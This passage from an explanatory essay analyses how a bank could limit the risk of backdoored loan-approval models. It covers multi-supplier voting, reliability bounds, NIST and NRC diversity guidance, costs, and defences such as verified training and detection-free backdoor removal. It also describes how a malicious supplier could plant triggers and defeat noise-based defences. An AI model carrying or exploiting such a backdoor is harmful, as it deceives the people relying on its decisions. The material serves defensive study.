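With C = 0.00001, p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002. If p_A and p_B both fell to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 0.00001 because of C. Guidance for the British civil nuclear industry recommends never claiming a probability below 0.00001 for common-cause faults. Unlike the common part of the beta-factor model, C doesn't shrink when the channels improve, which fits the bank's situation much better.

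### "Free of backdoors" is not "perfect"

The product bound does not necessarily apply to two models. Suppose the bank approves a loan only if models A and B both approve it. The bank has tested A thoroughly, and B comes from a second supplier and is probably free of backdoors. A failure means approving a loan that the bank should refuse.

Freedom from backdoors resembles perfection in that it is a property of the whole model, regardless of which loan application arrives. One can likewise give it a probability, the share of similar suppliers that deliver a clean model. Unlike a perfect channel, however, a clean model can still fail, for example by approving some bad loans.

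The attacker's choice of input weakens the bound more. Step 3 holds only for demands that arrive at random. An attacker with a backdoor in B will look for an application that also gets past A, so A's error rate on ordinary applications no longer applies. If the attacker can always find one, p_A is effectively 1 and the bound rises to p_B. With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, it rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the bank can't claim any risk reduction from testing A.

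In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference. This relaxation is useless against a backdoor, which also adds practically no failures on random inputs.

A truly perfect component, however, works correctly no matter who chooses the input. No learned loan model is perfect, but a short rule might be, such as never lending more than five times the applicant's verified income. Two programmers can read the whole rule and prove that the code implements it. Backdoors then can't produce a loan above the limit, even if every model has one, although an attacker can still get smaller bad loans. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which a simple monitor watches a complex system and raises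 an alarm when a safety property fails. Tools can generate such monitors automatically from a formal statement of the property.

The models must not be able to switch the rule off. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. An independent device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

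### What existing rules say about diversity

US federal agencies choose their security measures from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Three of its entries concern diversity.

- PL-8(2), Supplier Diversity, is about obtaining security controls from different suppliers. The supply-chain guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PL-8(2) Supplier Diversity* adds that an organisation should plan to replace a supplier that goes out of business or breaks its contract.
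- SR-3(1), Diverse Supply Base, calls for "a diverse set of sources" for components and services that the organisation names itself, as *SR-3 Supply Chain Controls and Processes* shows.
- SC-29, Heterogeneity, calls for diverse technologies in components that the organisation names. According to CSF Tools' *SC-29*, the guidance gives protection against common-mode failures as a reason, including those caused by supply chain attacks.

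This is the bank's reasoning in general terms, but the entries are weak as requirements. SC-29 is not in the Low, Moderate or High baseline, the standard sets of controls for systems of increasing sensitivity, so an agency can meet any of them without it. None of the three entries gives a measure of diversity or a rule for combining results.

They also do not mention machine-learning models, although an organisation could list a model among its components. In August 2025, NIST (2025) announced Release 5.2.0, a revision focused on software updates and patches. The announcement does not mention learned components or change the baselines.

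The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has gone further with digital control systems. In outline, it has long assumed that a latent design defect has disabled every copy of a digital system, and asked whether something sufficiently different would still keep the reactor safe. An earlier edition of its review guidance, *Guidance for Evaluation of Diversity and Defense-in-Depth*, explains that a software error can cause a common failure that defeats redundant hardware. The current edition, *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), covers common-cause failures from latent design defects.

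The approach carries over well to backdoors, even though they are deliberate and so aren't latent defects in the usual sense. It doesn't require anyone to detect a backdoor or estimate its likelihood. The bank can suppose that supplier A's model is hostile and work out what happens, then do the same for B, C, and each thing they share.

### What several suppliers cost

Three models cost about three times as much to run as one, but the bank can avoid most of the third model's cost by running two and using the third only if they disagree. The decisions are exactly those of a full two-out-of-three vote. If the three models are not unanimous on 3% of applications, and each is the odd one out equally often, a given pair disagrees on 2%, so the average cost is 2.02 model runs per application. If the third supplier runs its model as a service, it receives data for only 2% of applications.

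The vote can also lose answers that only the best model gets right. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of hard problems, a second solves 45% and a third 40%, and each weaker model solves only problems that the stronger ones also solve. A two-out-of-three vote then solves 45%, a quarter fewer than the best model alone, and a unanimous vote solves 40%. This loss matters little for a bank's routine loans but a lot for research or difficult programming, where people pay for the best model because the others can't do the work. As a compromise, the best model could do the work and the others could vote only on actions that could cause harm, though they may not understand the work well enough to judge.

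Abstention costs money even when nobody attacks. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about false shutdowns. A reactor's safety system may face a real emergency only once in many years, which reduces the risk from missed shutdowns, but it can shut the reactor down needlessly at any time. If requiring a unanimous vote sends 30,000 of the bank's million applications a year to clerks, at £4 each, abstention costs £120,000 a year. If there is also a 1% chance each year that someone exploits a backdoor in a single model, and the vote would stop every such attack, the vote covers the cost of the clerks when a successful attack would cost at least £12 million. A profile-cleaning service could cause a loss that large with 600 loans of £20,000.

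If the bank had no clerks and turned those 30,000 applicants away, losing £100 of profit on each, the vote would cost £3 million a year and the break-even loss would be £300 million. The vote may therefore be worth having only if the bank has a cheap and honest fallback.

Suppliers also replace their models, and each new version gives an attacker another opportunity. The bank has to repeat its tests each time, and a supplier that runs its model as a service may change it without warning. The bank should adopt new versions one supplier at a time, some weeks apart. If somebody has just corrupted a tool that two suppliers use, the corruption may then become public before both new versions are in service. A supplier may also close or withdraw its model, which would leave the bank with a two-model vote until it found a replacement.

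Only a handful of companies can train models at the frontier, so a bank that needs the strongest models may find two suppliers with little in common but not three. For ordinary software, Ashmore and colleagues mention running an older version beside the new one as a cheap source of diversity, provided the new version didn't fix a safety problem. An older model from the same supplier would give some protection against an attacker who got in after its release, but none against a supplier that was dishonest from the start.

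### Other defences that need no detection

Some alternatives to voting also work without finding the backdoor. One is verified training, in which the supplier proves that it trained the model correctly, and the proof must also cover the random numbers used. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more computation than honest training. Where verified training is practical, it protects better against a dishonest supplier than voting does, because the supplier can't cheat without failing the check.

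Adding noise at evaluation means running the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and taking the most common answer. This disrupts a trigger that depends on exact values, but it assumes that the model's answers are uncorrupted for most inputs close to the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how a malicious supplier can break this assumption by picking an application he wants approved and corrupting the answers for all inputs close to it. The model's measured accuracy hardly changes, because ordinary applications are almost never that close to the chosen one.

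The same 2024 paper shows that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers on a random 15% of sums. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the calculator work out x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. The chance of an error in any of the three steps is at most 45%. If the user repeats this enough times with fresh values of u, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one, even though the user never learns which sums the calculator gets wrong.

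For a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input in question, in such a way that each looks like an ordinary random input on its own.
2. Ask the model for its outputs on those two inputs, and extend the line through them to the input in question.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

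The model never receives the input the attacker chose. It receives only ordinary-looking inputs, and it can't be wrong on many of those without failing an accuracy test. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on trusting the supplier.

The method works only if the real relationship between inputs and outputs is simple, and its errors grow quickly with the number of inputs. With n inputs, the basic version guarantees an error of at most δ if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most ordinary inputs. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the model has to be accurate to within 0.0005. A bank with ten inputs and a nearly linear relationship could fit the formula on its own from a few dozen past loans, so the method saves effort only when there are far more inputs, and the errors then grow more. A refinement slows this growth if the noise in the real data is harmless.

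Another method in the paper works for functions such as shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from clean data, so the attacker has no influence on the result. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every kind of data. They describe their results as preliminary, and nothing comparable exists for language models.

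| Defence | What the buyer needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among suppliers | Suppliers with little in common | A shared cause, or inputs that fool clean models |
| Verified training | A written recipe, trustworthy random numbers, much more computation | Poisoned data or a flawed recipe |
| Noise at evaluation | A known limit on how much a trigger changes the input | A supplier who prepares for the noise |
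| Removal without detection | Correct answers that follow a simple, known form | A task that is not so simple |
| Short verified rule | A property that a short program can check | Any harm that the rule doesn't cover |

The bank could combine these defences by having one of its three models trained from its own recipe with proofs, buying the other two for their suppliers' expertise, and keeping the income rule. If it requires all three models to approve, the verified one limits what dishonest suppliers can do, even if both of the others are compromised.

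### A claim that the bank could defend

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The bank's case can't include the claim that any of the models is free of backdoors, or that three suppliers make an attack a million times less likely. It can include a conditional claim about its two-out-of-three vote:

> If an attacker controls one supplier but nothing the suppliers share, at most 4% of the attacker's bad applications will be approved.

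The bank can test the 4% figure without a real backdoor. It replaces one model with a program that approves everything, and hires testers to try to get bad loans past the other two. If 6 of 300 attempts succeed, the bank can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that quality is below 4%. It then repeats the exercise with each of the other models replaced. This is much better evidence than error rates on ordinary applications, because the testers choose their inputs as an attacker would, though a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

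| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls only one supplier | Separate owners, staff and computers; ancestry tests on the weights | Two suppliers merge, or a government can give orders to both |
| He controls nothing that they share | The table of data, base models and tools, with versions and dates | A poisoned dataset or corrupted library that reached two models |
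| Clean models refuse 96% of his applications | The tests with one model replaced | A new method of fooling clean models, or testers who were weaker than the attacker |
| Only the vote can release money | A voter short enough to read in full; models with no other access | A model that can write to the accounts, or a clerk who can override the vote |
| The evidence is current | Repeated tests for every new version | A supplier that changes its model without notice |
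| Two votes are always necessary | Tests with one model switched off | A system that falls back to a single model during an outage |

The doubts about the separate parts add together, so if the bank is 95% sure of the test result and 90% sure of everything else, it can be at least 85% sure of the whole claim. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar rule for two-channel systems, due to Littlewood and Povyakalo, as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

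The bank's managers will probably also want an overall figure, which has to rest on probabilities that nobody can test. The earlier estimate, that the vote is about 4.5 times better than a single model, assumed a 1% chance that each supplier is compromised and a 0.1% chance of a shared cause. If the chance of a shared cause is 1%, an attack succeeds with probability 0.020 against a single model and 0.0115 against the vote, which is then only about 1.7 times better. The bank should show its managers both results, and claim only the 1.7 times gain unless it can give a good reason for believing the 0.1% figure.
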